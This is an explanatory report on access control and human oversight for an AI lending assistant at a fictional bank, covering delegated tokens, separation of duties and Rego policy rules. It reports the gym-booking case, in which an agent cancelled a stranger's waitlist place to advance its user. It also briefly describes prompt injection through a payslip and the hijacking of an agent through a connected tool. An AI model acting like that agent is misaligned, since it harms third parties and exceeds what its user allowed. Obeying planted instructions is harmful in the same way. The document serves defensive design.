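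The OCC describes a human in the loop as someone who reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop as someone who actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

Mandatory human approval appears in Tier 3 and not in Tier 1 because the tiers describe a system together with its human checks, so a system with real approval lands in a lower tier. The rating therefore depends on how well the approval works. If the second officer approves every recommendation without reading it, the fictional lender's assistant belongs near the top of the table. A lender can avoid this problem by first rating each action as if nobody were checking it, and then choosing the check.

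The OCC warns about this weakness, and Crowell & Moring quote its concern that the human role could shrink to "a nominal click". Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) states that a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity, and the authority to reject, change, pause or stop an action. The summary adds that large numbers of approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to step in, can weaken oversight.

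A tool's tier also depends on what it can access or change. General coding assistance is in Tier 4, but the OCC puts help with changes to internal code or data access in Tier 2. At the fictional lender, a coding assistant that can edit the policy engine's rules could raise the $25,000 authority limit. The lender should forbid such edits, or at least require approval for each one from someone who did not request it.

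The framework is a resource for examiners, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. Departing from it is not enough for a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to correct. Under standards in effect since 2 November, OCC examiners need an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk to issue one. The framework also covers only institutions that the OCC supervises, although Steptoe notes that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own in September. Even so, examiners may refer to the OCC document in upcoming examinations, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). A lender can reasonably borrow the framework's factors without claiming that its tiers are a legal standard.

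### The gap in US model-risk guidance

US banks already had a well-developed process, known as model risk management, for checking software that produces estimates. It includes testing a model before use, having someone independent validate it, and monitoring its results. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The new version is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

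OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It defines a model narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This leaves out simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use.

The guidance clearly covers only one of the fictional lender's four pieces of software, the scoring model. The assistant is generative AI, and the affordability calculator does simple arithmetic. The policy engine, which compares a ratio with 40% and an amount with $25,000, is deterministic rule-based software. Comparing two numbers is hardly a complex quantitative method, although someone could argue that the 40% cap rests on a statistical theory of default. The guidance may therefore not cover the assistant or the rules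 that restrict it.

Before April, an OCC handbook partly addressed this problem. According to IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management*, the handbook called for risk management in proportion to a tool's extent and complexity, whether or not the tool counted as a model. The OCC withdrew the handbook along with the 2011 guidance. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that banks now have to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves.

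The November framework narrows the gap, because the OCC wrote it mainly for generative and agentic systems and it covers safeguards. But neither document is enforceable. Banks can also organise their checks around an official list of models, and a policy engine may not be on it. If an employee then enters an authority limit of $250,000 instead of $25,000, the engine will enforce the limit as entered and no model validation will catch the mistake. The lender should therefore include both the assistant and the policy engine in its inventory and test them, whether or not it classifies them as models.

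### Choosing a level for each action

Five of the six criteria describe the action, while the lender chooses the sixth, autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. It defines five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the fictional lender, the second officer is an approver when the assistant proposes a loan, and staff are observers when it executes an action alone. A more capable model might read payslips better, but the lender doesn't have to give it access to `book_loan`.

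The lender can rate each action from 1 to 3 on the other five criteria, but it shouldn't average the ratings. A refusal letter might get 3 for customer harm and legal effect, 2 for reversibility, and 1 for money at risk and data sensitivity. The average is 2.0, so a lender that required approval only for averages above 2 would let the assistant send refusals by itself. Letting the highest rating decide is safer. The assistant may then execute an action only if every rating is 1, and otherwise it may at most propose the action. The lender forbids an action if a mistake could be severe and the assistant has no good reason to request it.

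Reversibility is easy to overrate because reversing a decision does not always undo its consequences. A lender can withdraw a mistaken refusal the next day, but by then the applicant may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere.

The OCC prescribes no scoring formula, so this method and the table below are one reasonable choice for the fictional lender.

| Action | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
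| Summarise the case file for an officer | Explain | Changes no record; the officer can check it against the documents |
| Tell an applicant about a fee or rate | Explain, using approved text only | A wrong answer can cost the applicant money |
| Run the affordability calculator for an officer | Execute | Changes no account; anyone can repeat the calculation |
| Remind an applicant about a missing payslip | Execute, with a fixed template and a limit of two | Little harm; easy to correct |
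| Order a credit report | Propose | Needs a lawful purpose; the inquiry may affect the applicant's credit score |
| Correct the recorded income or debts | Propose | A wrong figure changes every later ratio |
| Recommend approval or refusal | Propose | May settle the outcome in practice |
| Send a refusal letter | Propose | Has legal effect; the applicant may act on it at once |
| Book the loan | Propose | Creates a debt |
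| Change the account that will receive the money | Forbidden | Invites fraud; staff confirm changes with the applicant directly |
| Release the money | Propose | The lender may be unable to recover it |

"Propose" in the last row does not give the assistant access to the payment system. The second officer approves the terms, and a separate program pays the approved amount to the account on file.

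The reminder is in a lower category than its closest OCC example, messages that an agent initiates to customers, which are in Tier 2. The fixed template justifies the difference. The assistant can only choose which document to ask for, so it cannot promise a rate or hint at a decision. The template also has to stay informal. Under Regulation B, a lender can send a formal notice of incompleteness that sets a deadline, and if the applicant misses it, the lender need not consider the application further. That notice has legal effect, so it needs its own entry in the table, at "propose".

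### Explanations and recommendations that decide the outcome

An assistant can harm a customer without executing anything. Suppose that a year after taking the $18,000 loan, the borrower asks whether early repayment costs extra. The contract sets a fee of 2% of the balance, but the assistant answers that there is none. The borrower still owes about $15,200, so a borrower who repays on that advice is charged about $304. The assistant called no tool, so the gateway in front of the loan system had nothing to check.

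The OCC considers that false statements about fees, interest rates, account status and bank policies could create legal liability and harm customers. According to the National Law Review, the OCC encourages banks to limit what a system may tell customers automatically, verify higher-stakes answers, and correct mistakes promptly. The table therefore restricts fee answers to approved text. If no approved text answers the question, the assistant passes it to an employee.

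Some explanations are also decisions. The applicant might ask in the lender's chat window, "Would I get $30,000?" The assistant calculates a ratio of 42.3% and replies that the lender would decline the request. Regulation B's official commentary treats an inquiry as an application once the lender has evaluated the consumer's information, decided to decline and told the consumer. The lender may therefore owe the applicant a notice of adverse action, even though nobody has opened a case file. In the EU, the same reply would be a refusal made by software alone.

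A prompt telling the assistant not to prejudge applications would be weak protection, as any prompt would. The lender can instead deny the customer-facing assistant access to the calculator and the case file. The assistant can then explain in general how the lender works out a debt-to-income ratio and invite the person to apply. It could still calculate the ratio from figures the person types into the chat, so the lender should also check these conversations.

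When the assistant only makes a recommendation, a person makes the formal decision, but the recommendation may still settle the outcome, as SCHUFA's score did. Even a summary with no recommendation can have that effect. Suppose the applicant's latest payslip shows a raise from $5,000 to $5,600 a month and the assistant leaves it out. With the correct income, the ratio on $30,000 would be 37.8%, which is within the cap. An officer who relies on the summary would refuse a loan that a colleague with a higher authority limit could have approved.

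Letting the assistant explain or propose is therefore safe only if someone can still notice when it is wrong. For refusals, the lender could remove the recommendation and have the assistant list the relevant facts with links to the documents. Officers would need longer for each file, but they would have to reach their own view.

### The case for automatic execution

Requiring approval for everything also has drawbacks. Suppose the lender receives 600 applications a month and sends two reminders for each. At one minute per approval, officers would spend 20 hours a month approving 1,200 reminders. Applicants would wait longer for no real benefit, and officers might get used to clicking "approve" and do the same with loans. The OCC's warning about large numbers of approvals is therefore also a reason to let harmless actions run without approval.

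The OCC also mentions other benefits, including faster and more consistent service, lower costs and less manual work. PYMNTS reports that the FSB counts reduced competitiveness and a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI. A lender might therefore want to go beyond reminders and automatically book loans under $5,000. If it makes 200 of these loans a month and an officer needs ten minutes for each, automation would free about 33 hours a month.

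That case is weaker than it looks because fixed rules would provide much of the speed and consistency. An ordinary program can compare a ratio with a cap and book a loan without a language model. The assistant adds the ability to read untidy documents, but it can also misread them, for example by taking $1,450 as $1,150. If the lender gets income and debts from a reliable source, it may not need the assistant for this decision.

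Automated mistakes can also repeat. A loan officer may approve one bad loan, but a flaw in how the assistant reads one bank's statements affects every applicant who uses that bank. Fraudsters who find a payslip that gets past the assistant will use it again. A limit of ten automatic loans a day, each under $5,000, would keep the amount lent automatically below $50,000 a day. The OCC framework includes similar controls, such as rate limits and circuit breakers, which stop a system when something looks wrong.

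A human on the loop helps only if that person can act in time. If the payment system releases the money two seconds after booking, an employee watching a screen can do little to stop a bad loan. The lender could add a two-hour wait between booking and payment, which would give the employee time to intervene and which most applicants would barely notice.

These controls make a narrow kind of automatic lending defensible, at least where the law allows it, but it should not be the starting point. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, described AI moving from an input to human decisions, to a co-pilot, to an agent that acts on its own. He wanted banks to have proper controls and clear accountability in place before each step. A lender can apply this advice to one action at a time, for example by automating reminders while still requiring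 an officer to approve loans of every size.

A good record is evidence for moving an action up a level, but it takes many cases to show that errors are rare. Suppose the officer reviews 500 small-loan proposals and finds no mistakes. If the cases are independent and the officer would have noticed every mistake, a standard approximation puts the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate at 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. At that limit, a lender making 200 loans a month could make slightly more than one bad loan a month. The lender can decide whether to accept that risk, but it should start counting again after a major model update, because the 500 proposals came from different software.

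## Giving the assistant an identity and limited permissions

To stop the assistant from executing an action marked "propose" in a table, the lender also has to give the assistant an account without permission to book or approve, and the gateway has to identify which requests come from that account. If the assistant logs in with the second officer's password, the gateway treats its requests as the officer's and lets an approval through.

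### A separate identity

Security engineers use the word "principal" for any person or program that can make requests of a system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the agency's counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends making each agent a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys. The firm keeps a registry of approved agents, links each one to its roles, and refuses any agent or key not in the registry. It also periodically compares the registry with the agents actually running, since a team may have connected one without telling anybody.

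The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that a firm tie each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, so that someone answers for it. It also recommends recording the capacity in which the agent acted. At the fictional lender, the log should distinguish the reminders about missing payslips that the assistant sends by itself from the credit memo it drafts for the first officer.

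The lender should register a separate identity for each job, even when several jobs use the same model. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that tasks that share a model can differ in their identities and permissions. The chat window for applicants and the officers' assistant may both run on one language model, but only the officers' assistant needs to open case files.

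An identity shows which program sent a request, but not whether the request is sensible. An assistant that has followed an instruction hidden in a payslip still presents valid keys.

### Three ways to log in

A shared service account, which several programs use with one password or key, is the quickest to set up. The log then records that an account such as "lending-service" opened a file, but not which program opened it or for whom. The account also needs every permission that any of its programs needs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that a firm shares among several agents or never changes.

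The lender could instead let the assistant use the officer's own credentials. This is an improvement, because the assistant can't open files that the officer couldn't. But it gains every power the officer has, so when it works for the second officer it can approve loans. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and warns that it creates gaps in accountability, because the receiving service can't tell the agent from the user. If a bad approval turns up in the log, the officer has no way to prove that the assistant made it, and could also blame the assistant for a loan they approved themselves.

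A delegated token avoids both problems. A token is a small signed file that a program presents with each request in place of a password. When the first officer logs in and opens the file for applicant A-1042, the lender's identity server could issue this one to the assistant (simplified here):

```
{
  "sub": "first-officer",
  "act": { "sub": "lending-assistant" },
  "scope": "read_case create_proposal",
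  "case": "A-1042",
  "expires": "10:15"
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the officer who delegated the work, and `act` identifies the assistant doing it. The loan system checks the signature, so the assistant can't change a name or extend the expiry time without invalidating the token. If the server issued the token at 10:00, someone who stole it could use it for at most 15 minutes, and only to access one applicant's file.

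The two name fields come from OAuth token exchange, an existing standard. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), the standard can record a chain of delegation but does not narrow the authority at each step. If the assistant hands the bank statements to another agent, the lender has to make sure that agent receives a read-only token. The standard also does not include the `case` field, so the lender must program the loan system to check it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes common fields for a delegation's purpose and constraints, such as time limits, but most software won't recognise them.

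### Roles and the intersection rule

RBAC has a formal definition built on four sets: users, roles, permissions and sessions. A user can be a person or a program. A permission is an action on a type of record, such as approving a proposal. One list assigns users to roles, and another assigns permissions to roles. A session is a period of work by a single user, who activates some or all of the roles assigned to them. The permissions available in a session s are

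permissions(s) = { p : at least one role active in s includes p }

Under this definition, users get permissions only through roles, so anything a role doesn't grant is denied by default. Sessions let an officer who holds two roles work with only one of them active.

Delegated work involves two sessions, the assistant's and the employee's. The assistant may do only what both allow:

effective permissions = permissions(assistant's session) ∩ permissions(employee's session)

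The sign ∩ means intersection, the permissions that appear in both sets. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) uses this rule and intersects the result with a third set, the limits set by the task's context. IMDA's looser rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That rule alone would still let the second officer give the assistant the power to approve.

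The matrix applies the intersection rule to the fictional lender. The last two columns follow from the first three.

| Permission | Assistant | First officer | Second officer | Loan system | Assistant working for first officer | Assistant working for second officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the case file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run the affordability calculator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
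| Create a proposal | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Confirm income and debts | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Approve or refuse a proposal | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Book an approved loan | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

If the second officer asks the assistant to approve the $18,000 loan, the gateway blocks the request because the assistant lacks permission to approve loans. It also blocks a request from that officer to create a proposal, because the officer lacks permission to create one.

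Some banks already limit agents to drafting. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to read tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. A predefined workflow starts the agents, and designated employees validate the memo. IMDA's published case study shows that a bank can work this way, but it doesn't report how often the drafts are wrong.

### Conditions that roles cannot express

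The matrix doesn't include the loan amount. The lender could create a role called "approver up to $25,000", but with four authority limits, three types of loan and ten branches, it would need 120 such roles. Some conditions don't fit into a role at all, such as those that depend on the relationship between the officer and the applicant. For example, the second officer should not approve a loan to their own sister.

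ABAC adds these conditions by using facts about the requester, the action, the record and the circumstances. The lender might allow an approval only if

- the officer holds the approver role;
- the applicant's total borrowing, including pending requests, is within the officer's authority limit;
- the officer has declared no family or business tie to the applicant;
- the branch is open.

The policy engine can make the wrong decision if the facts it receives are wrong. It should read the amount from the proposal that the loan system will book, not from the assistant's description of it. An officer who hides a family tie will pass the third condition. The fourth would block someone using a stolen token at 3 a.m. but not at 3 p.m., and it would also block an honest officer who works late.

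Zhou and Zhang add that information can help with a decision without conferring authority. Suppose an email in the case file says that a regional manager has agreed to the $30,000 loan. The assistant may point the email out to the officer, but the policy engine should recognise the manager's approval only if the manager entered it under their own login.

### Two people for every loan

Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. Under a static rule, nobody may hold both the preparer and approver roles, and the lender can check this before any application arrives. A small branch may find that too strict, because one absence can stop all lending. A dynamic rule lets an officer hold both roles but not use them on the same loan, so the officer may prepare one applicant's loan and approve another's on the same day.

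Many RBAC systems implement the dynamic rule by preventing a user from activating both roles in one session. For loans this isn't enough, because an officer could prepare a proposal, log out, and log in again as an approver. The loan system has to check that the preparer and approver named on each proposal are different people.

An assistant makes that comparison easy to defeat. Suppose the second officer temporarily holds both roles while a colleague is on leave. The officer activates the preparer role, asks the assistant to draft the $18,000 proposal, then switches roles and approves it. If the record lists the assistant as the requester, the requester and the approver have different names and the check passes, even though only one person has considered the loan. The lender therefore needs a stricter rule:

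approver ≠ requester, and approver ≠ anyone for whom the requester acted

Under this rule, a proposal that the assistant drafts for an officer counts as that officer's request. The delegated token supplies the officer's name. The loan system should copy both names into the proposal, because the token will probably have expired by the time anyone approves the proposal. If an approver has the assistant raise the amount to $20,000, that is a new request from the approver, and someone else must approve it. If the assistant creates a proposal during a scheduled run, with no officer logged in, the officer who then confirms the figures should count as the requester.

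When an action needs a second person's approval, another agent should not count as that person. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a human approver as well when the stakes are high. A checking agent may catch some mistakes, but if both agents use the same model, they may both misread $1,450 on a bank statement as $1,150.

Accountants separated duties long before computers existed. The idea became prominent in computer security through a paper that David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented in April 1987. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held that October, summarises their argument that earlier research had concentrated on confidentiality, which mattered most to the military, and had neglected integrity,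 which businesses needed to keep their records correct. Clark and Wilson based their policy on separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", in which people change records only through programs that keep the records consistent. At the fictional lender, the `book_loan` program creates the debt and its payment schedule together or creates neither, and nobody types a new balance into the database.

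Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, later tested these ideas against a product that many firms used to protect financial transactions. The product enforced dynamic separation of duties efficiently, but it met neither the US government's security criteria of the time nor Clark and Wilson's rules. A lender choosing software should therefore test whether one person's logins are enough to get a loan approved, rather than rely on a certificate.

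### The confused deputy

The intersection rule also prevents a much older kind of mistake. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. A University of Texas at Austin lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explains that the compiler had permission to update the billing file, but customers did not. When a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that file and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

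A confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that is led to use them on behalf of someone who lacks them. At the fictional lender, a call-centre clerk who is not allowed to read bank statements might ask the assistant to summarise those of applicant A-1042. If the assistant uses a shared service account with access to every file, it will produce the summary. Under the intersection rule, the gateway refuses the request because the clerk does not have permission to read the statements.

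The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical firm that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes.

The rule protects less when the employee also has broad access. Suppose the first officer may read every applicant's file, and a payslip contains a hidden instruction to copy a neighbour's income into the credit memo. Both the officer and the assistant may read the neighbour's file, so the rule allows the request. A token limited to case A-1042 would block it, but the hidden instruction could still cause a false proposal for A-1042 itself, which is one reason a person reviews each proposal.

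### The gym booking

A case from Australia shows why the server that holds the records must check permissions. In August 2026 ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked a personal AI agent to book his gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform, and used Anthropic's Claude model. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third, and then could not put the person back. It told him that the booking system's API, the interface that other programs use, had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations".

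Some reports describe the loss of a confirmed class booking, but in its quoted messages the agent refers to a place on the waiting list. All the press accounts rely on the ABC story, and the explanation of the flaw comes from the agent itself. In a statement the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as an example of an agent achieving a goal in a way its user had not intended.

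It was also a failure of access control. Andrew had no right to cancel a stranger's place, so the intersection of his permissions and the agent's could not include it. But the booking server never compared the two sets of permissions. It could cancel any reservation and did so for someone entitled to cancel only his own, which makes it the confused deputy. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that specialists likened the flaw to "Broken Object Level Authorization", a common weakness in which a system fails to check whether a user may change a particular record.

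Hiding the "cancel" button for other people's bookings would not have stopped the agent, because it called the API directly. A commentary in SC Media warns brokerage firms about a similar gap, where an order limit appears on the screen but the server doesn't enforce it.

At the fictional lender, the assistant might call `propose_loan` with case number A-1043 instead of A-1042. The loan system should compare that number with the one in the token and check that the first officer is assigned to the case. A delegated token provides the information for these checks, but a server that skips them is as exposed as the gym's.

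### Read access

An assistant with read-only access may still see more than it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the user it serves. The same problem arises within a single document. An assistant reading an applicant's bank statement needs the income and debt payments, but not a clinic payment or a union subscription.

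The lender could use an ordinary program to extract the salary and loan payments and pass only those to the assistant. The program might miss a debt with an unusual label, so the first officer should still check the original statement.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) lists the right to infer separately from the right to access data. For example, an assistant may be allowed to work out a customer's income from a bank statement but not to infer an illness from it. A gateway can't enforce that restriction, because the inference happens inside the model, but it can be enforced by removing any payments to clinics before the assistant reads the statement.

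Reading a record is also different from disclosing it. If a vendor hosts the model, every statement the assistant reads leaves the lender's systems, and Zhou and Zhang treat that transfer as needing its own permission. Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. *Bounded Agents* describes a token that lets an agent read documents and send email, but doesn't stop it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider. The lender's fixed reminder template prevents this.

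Even with these limits, the lender would be going beyond the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to use agentic AI only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, because a loan file contains a lot of it. A lender that goes ahead should record why it accepts the risk.

### Permissions that outlive the task

Suppose the first officer transfers to the marketing department at noon, and the assistant holds a token that the identity server issued at 11:55. If the loan system checks only the signature and the expiry time, the assistant can keep reading the file until 12:10. Looking up the officer's current roles at each request prevents this but adds a short delay. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise requires checking both the agent's identity and its delegated authority at every request.

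After its token expires, the assistant may still have a summary of the bank statements in its memory, and an officer with no access to the case could ask for it. The lender should either delete these summaries when the case closes or apply the same permission checks to the assistant's memory as to the original files.

An approval can also remain usable after it has served its purpose. Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry may repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the loan system books the $18,000 loan but its confirmation gets lost, the program that requested the booking may try again and create a second $18,000 debt. The lender can prevent this by giving each proposal a unique number that the loan system accepts only once.

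## Checking each proposed action with a policy engine

The assistant's permission to create proposals covers both an $18,000 loan and a $30,000 one, so the fictional lender also has to check each request. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer around AI agents, describes the same gap in identity systems, which govern who may act but not whether a particular action should go ahead. Monitoring software doesn't fill the gap, because it records actions only after they have taken effect. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "action control" for rules that apply at the moment an agent acts.

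### One request from start to finish

Suppose the first officer asks the assistant to propose the $18,000 loan. The assistant's output contains a call to `propose_loan` with the case number, amount, rate and term. It may also contain a remark that the ratio is comfortably within the cap. The gateway, the lender's enforcement point, extracts the parameters, checks the token that came with the call and ignores the remark.

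The gateway then collects the facts the rules need. It reads the confirmed income and debts from the loan system and runs the affordability calculator itself on the amount in the proposal. The policy engine receives this input:

```
{
  "caller": "lending-assistant",
  "action": "propose_loan",
  "request": {
    "case": "A-1042", "amount": 18000,
    "annual_rate": 0.12, "months": 60
  },
  "facts": {
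    "figures_confirmed": true,
    "ratio": 0.37008,
    "total_borrowing": 18000
  }
}
```

The assistant chose the action and supplied the contents of `request`. Everything under `facts` comes from the lender's own systems, so a figure the assistant misread reaches the engine only if the first officer has confirmed it.

The engine evaluates its rules and returns a decision to the gateway. The gateway forwards the call to the target system if the decision is "allow", places the proposal in an officer's queue if it is "escalate", and returns a refusal to the assistant if it is "deny". The gateway logs the request, the facts, the version of the rules and the decision before it forwards anything, so a crash cannot leave an executed action without a record, and it adds the outcome afterwards.

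*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) names two conditions that any such check depends on, even if its rules are perfect. The system must intercept every action before it has an effect, and the facts it gives the engine must be true.

Facts can also change while a proposal waits. If the applicant takes on another debt of $200 a month before the second officer reviews the file, the ratio on $18,000 rises to 41.0%. The program that books approved loans should therefore also go through the gateway, using current facts, and the gateway should stop the booking if the loan no longer passes.

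### A short rule set in Rego

Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine, and firms write its rules in the Rego language. The rules below cover requests from the assistant, and the booking program needs its own rules.

```
package lender.assistant

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
    may_execute
    count(denials) == 0
}

decision := "escalate" if {
    may_propose
    count(denials) == 0
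}

may_execute if {
    input.action == "send_reminder"
    input.facts.document_missing
    input.facts.reminders_sent < 2
}

may_propose if {
    input.action == "propose_loan"
    input.facts.figures_confirmed
    is_number(input.facts.ratio)
    approver
}

approver := "second_officer" if input.facts.total_borrowing <= 25000
approver := "senior_officer" if input.facts.total_borrowing > 25000

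denials contains "ratio_over_cap" if {
    input.action == "propose_loan"
    input.facts.ratio > 0.40
    not input.facts.exception_approved
}

denials contains "booking_forbidden" if input.action == "book_loan"
```

The `package` line names the rule set. The next line is the default deny, which makes the answer "deny" if no other rule produces a decision.

A rule in braces holds only if every line inside it is true. The engine therefore returns "allow" when the assistant may execute the action and the `denials` set is empty. It returns "escalate" when the assistant may propose the action and `denials` is empty. The line `count(denials) == 0` gives denial precedence, since a single entry in the set blocks both results however many permissions apply.

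The `may_execute` rule covers only the reminder. It requires that a document is missing and that the gateway has sent fewer than two reminders. The `may_propose` rule requires figures that the first officer has confirmed, a numeric ratio, and an approver. The two `approver` lines determine the approver from the applicant's total borrowing, including pending requests. The proposal goes to the second officer if that total is $25,000 or less, and otherwise to a senior officer with a higher authority limit.

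The last two rules fill the `denials` set. One adds an entry if the ratio exceeds 40% and nobody has approved an exception. The other adds an entry for any call to `book_loan`.

The line `is_number(input.facts.ratio)` is needed in case the ratio is missing. Rego treats a comparison that uses a missing fact as undefined, and the rule containing the comparison does not hold. If the calculator fails and the input has no ratio, the cap rule therefore adds nothing to `denials`. Without the `is_number` line, the proposal would go to the second officer with its affordability unchecked. The word `not` has the opposite effect. If the input contains nothing about an exception, `not input.facts.exception_approved` is true and the denial stands. Anyone who writes such rules should check what happens when each fact is absent.

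Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, has both safeguards built in. It denies any request that no `permit` policy covers, and a matching `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`. But Cedar returns only allow or deny, so to get the third outcome the lender would have to run two checks, such as whether the assistant may execute the action and, if not, whether it may propose it.

### Three requests and a forbidden one

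The table runs the rules on the assistant's requests for the original applicant.

| Request | Facts from the lender's systems | Decision | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_reminder` for the latest pay stub | Pay stub missing; no reminders sent | Allow | Sends the fixed template |
| `propose_loan` for $18,000 | Figures confirmed; ratio 37.0%; total borrowing $18,000 | Escalate | Puts the proposal in the second officer's queue |
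| `propose_loan` for $30,000 | Figures confirmed; ratio 42.3%; total borrowing $30,000 | Deny: `ratio_over_cap` | Returns a refusal; no officer receives the proposal |
| `book_loan` for any amount | Any | Deny: `booking_forbidden` | Leaves the loan system unchanged |

After the $30,000 denial, that loan can proceed only through a documented exception request. The first officer files it under their own login and gives a reason, such as that the applicant will soon finish paying off a car loan that costs $200 a month, which would lower the ratio to 38.3%. If a senior officer accepts the reason, the loan system records an exception for this loan on these terms, `exception_approved` becomes true, and the same proposal produces "escalate". The proposal then goes to a senior officer because the amount exceeds $25,000, and that officer may still refuse it. The assistant can help draft the reason,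 but default deny blocks it from filing the request because no rule allows it to.

A direct call from the assistant to `book_loan` always fails, even for an $18,000 loan that the second officer has approved or a $30,000 loan with an exception on file, because the booking program does the booking. The call would fail without the last rule, since the assistant's role lacks the permission and the default is to deny. The last rule denies the call explicitly to protect against a later mistake. If someone adds a broad rule that allows every action on approved loans, the entry in `denials` will still override it.

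### The model proposes and the rules decide

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to combine a language model with written rules. Checking each proposed action with a policy engine follows the pattern called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model suggests an action, and a rule allows it, refuses it with a reason, or limits what the model may suggest next.

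Their example program comes from university admissions, but it would also suit a lender. A model must tell an applicant which documents a degree requires. Its prompt lists three actions: look up the requirements, send an offer of admission, and finish. The task grants only the first and last, so the rules reject an offer as "not granted for this task". The program adds the rejection to the model's next prompt, and stops after four steps if the model has not finished. The rules accept "finish" only if the record shows a successful look-up, so the model cannot end the task just by stating that it is done. A lender could treat "I have booked the loan" the same way and check that the new account exists before accepting the statement.

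When few options are acceptable, Handschuh and colleagues recommend working them out first and letting the model choose among them. For the original applicant, the cap leaves room for a payment of $550 a month, which repays about $24,700 over 60 months at 12%. If the gateway gives the assistant that figure at the start, the assistant has no reason to propose $30,000, but the engine should still check each proposal.

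Checking each proposed action limits what the assistant can do, but it doesn't ensure that the proposals are good. An $18,000 loan that passes every rule may still be a poor choice for someone who needs only $12,000.

Evidence for this pattern is thin. Handschuh and colleagues report one demonstration run and no measurement that isolates the pattern's effect. They also tested a related design, in which rules decide what to ask in an interview and what follows from the answers. On synthetic intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions, that design reached the right decision in all 770 runs. A model applying the same rules by itself was right in only 31 of 60 runs at 96 questions. In a telephone-triage test, the model alone did better at first, getting 274 of 280 cases right, while the combined system of rules and model got 243. The combined system's errors had a single cause, in the model that judged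 the callers' answers, and after a correction there it got 278 right. The interview results clearly favour using rules when the rule list is long. The triage result is closer to the lender's problem, because the rules there worked from answers that a model had misjudged.

### Singapore's SAFR white paper

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a white paper that sets out a similar architecture for finance as a whole, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR. Banks and technology companies helped to write it. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, counts eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. (Boksic writes for Treblle, which sells software that monitors APIs, and argues that SAFR needs such software underneath it.)

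SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the checkpoint has four components, which share a record called the governance envelope. The envelope records what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The fictional lender has a counterpart to each component.

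| SAFR component | What it does | Counterpart at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Matches each proposed action to a registered agent before any other check | The registry and the delegated token |
| Controls repository | Holds the rules, drawn from law, company policy, products and customers' mandates | The Rego rule set |
| Disposition engine | Checks the action against the rules and returns an outcome | The policy engine |
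| Audit log | Keeps an append-only record that reveals tampering | The gateway's log |

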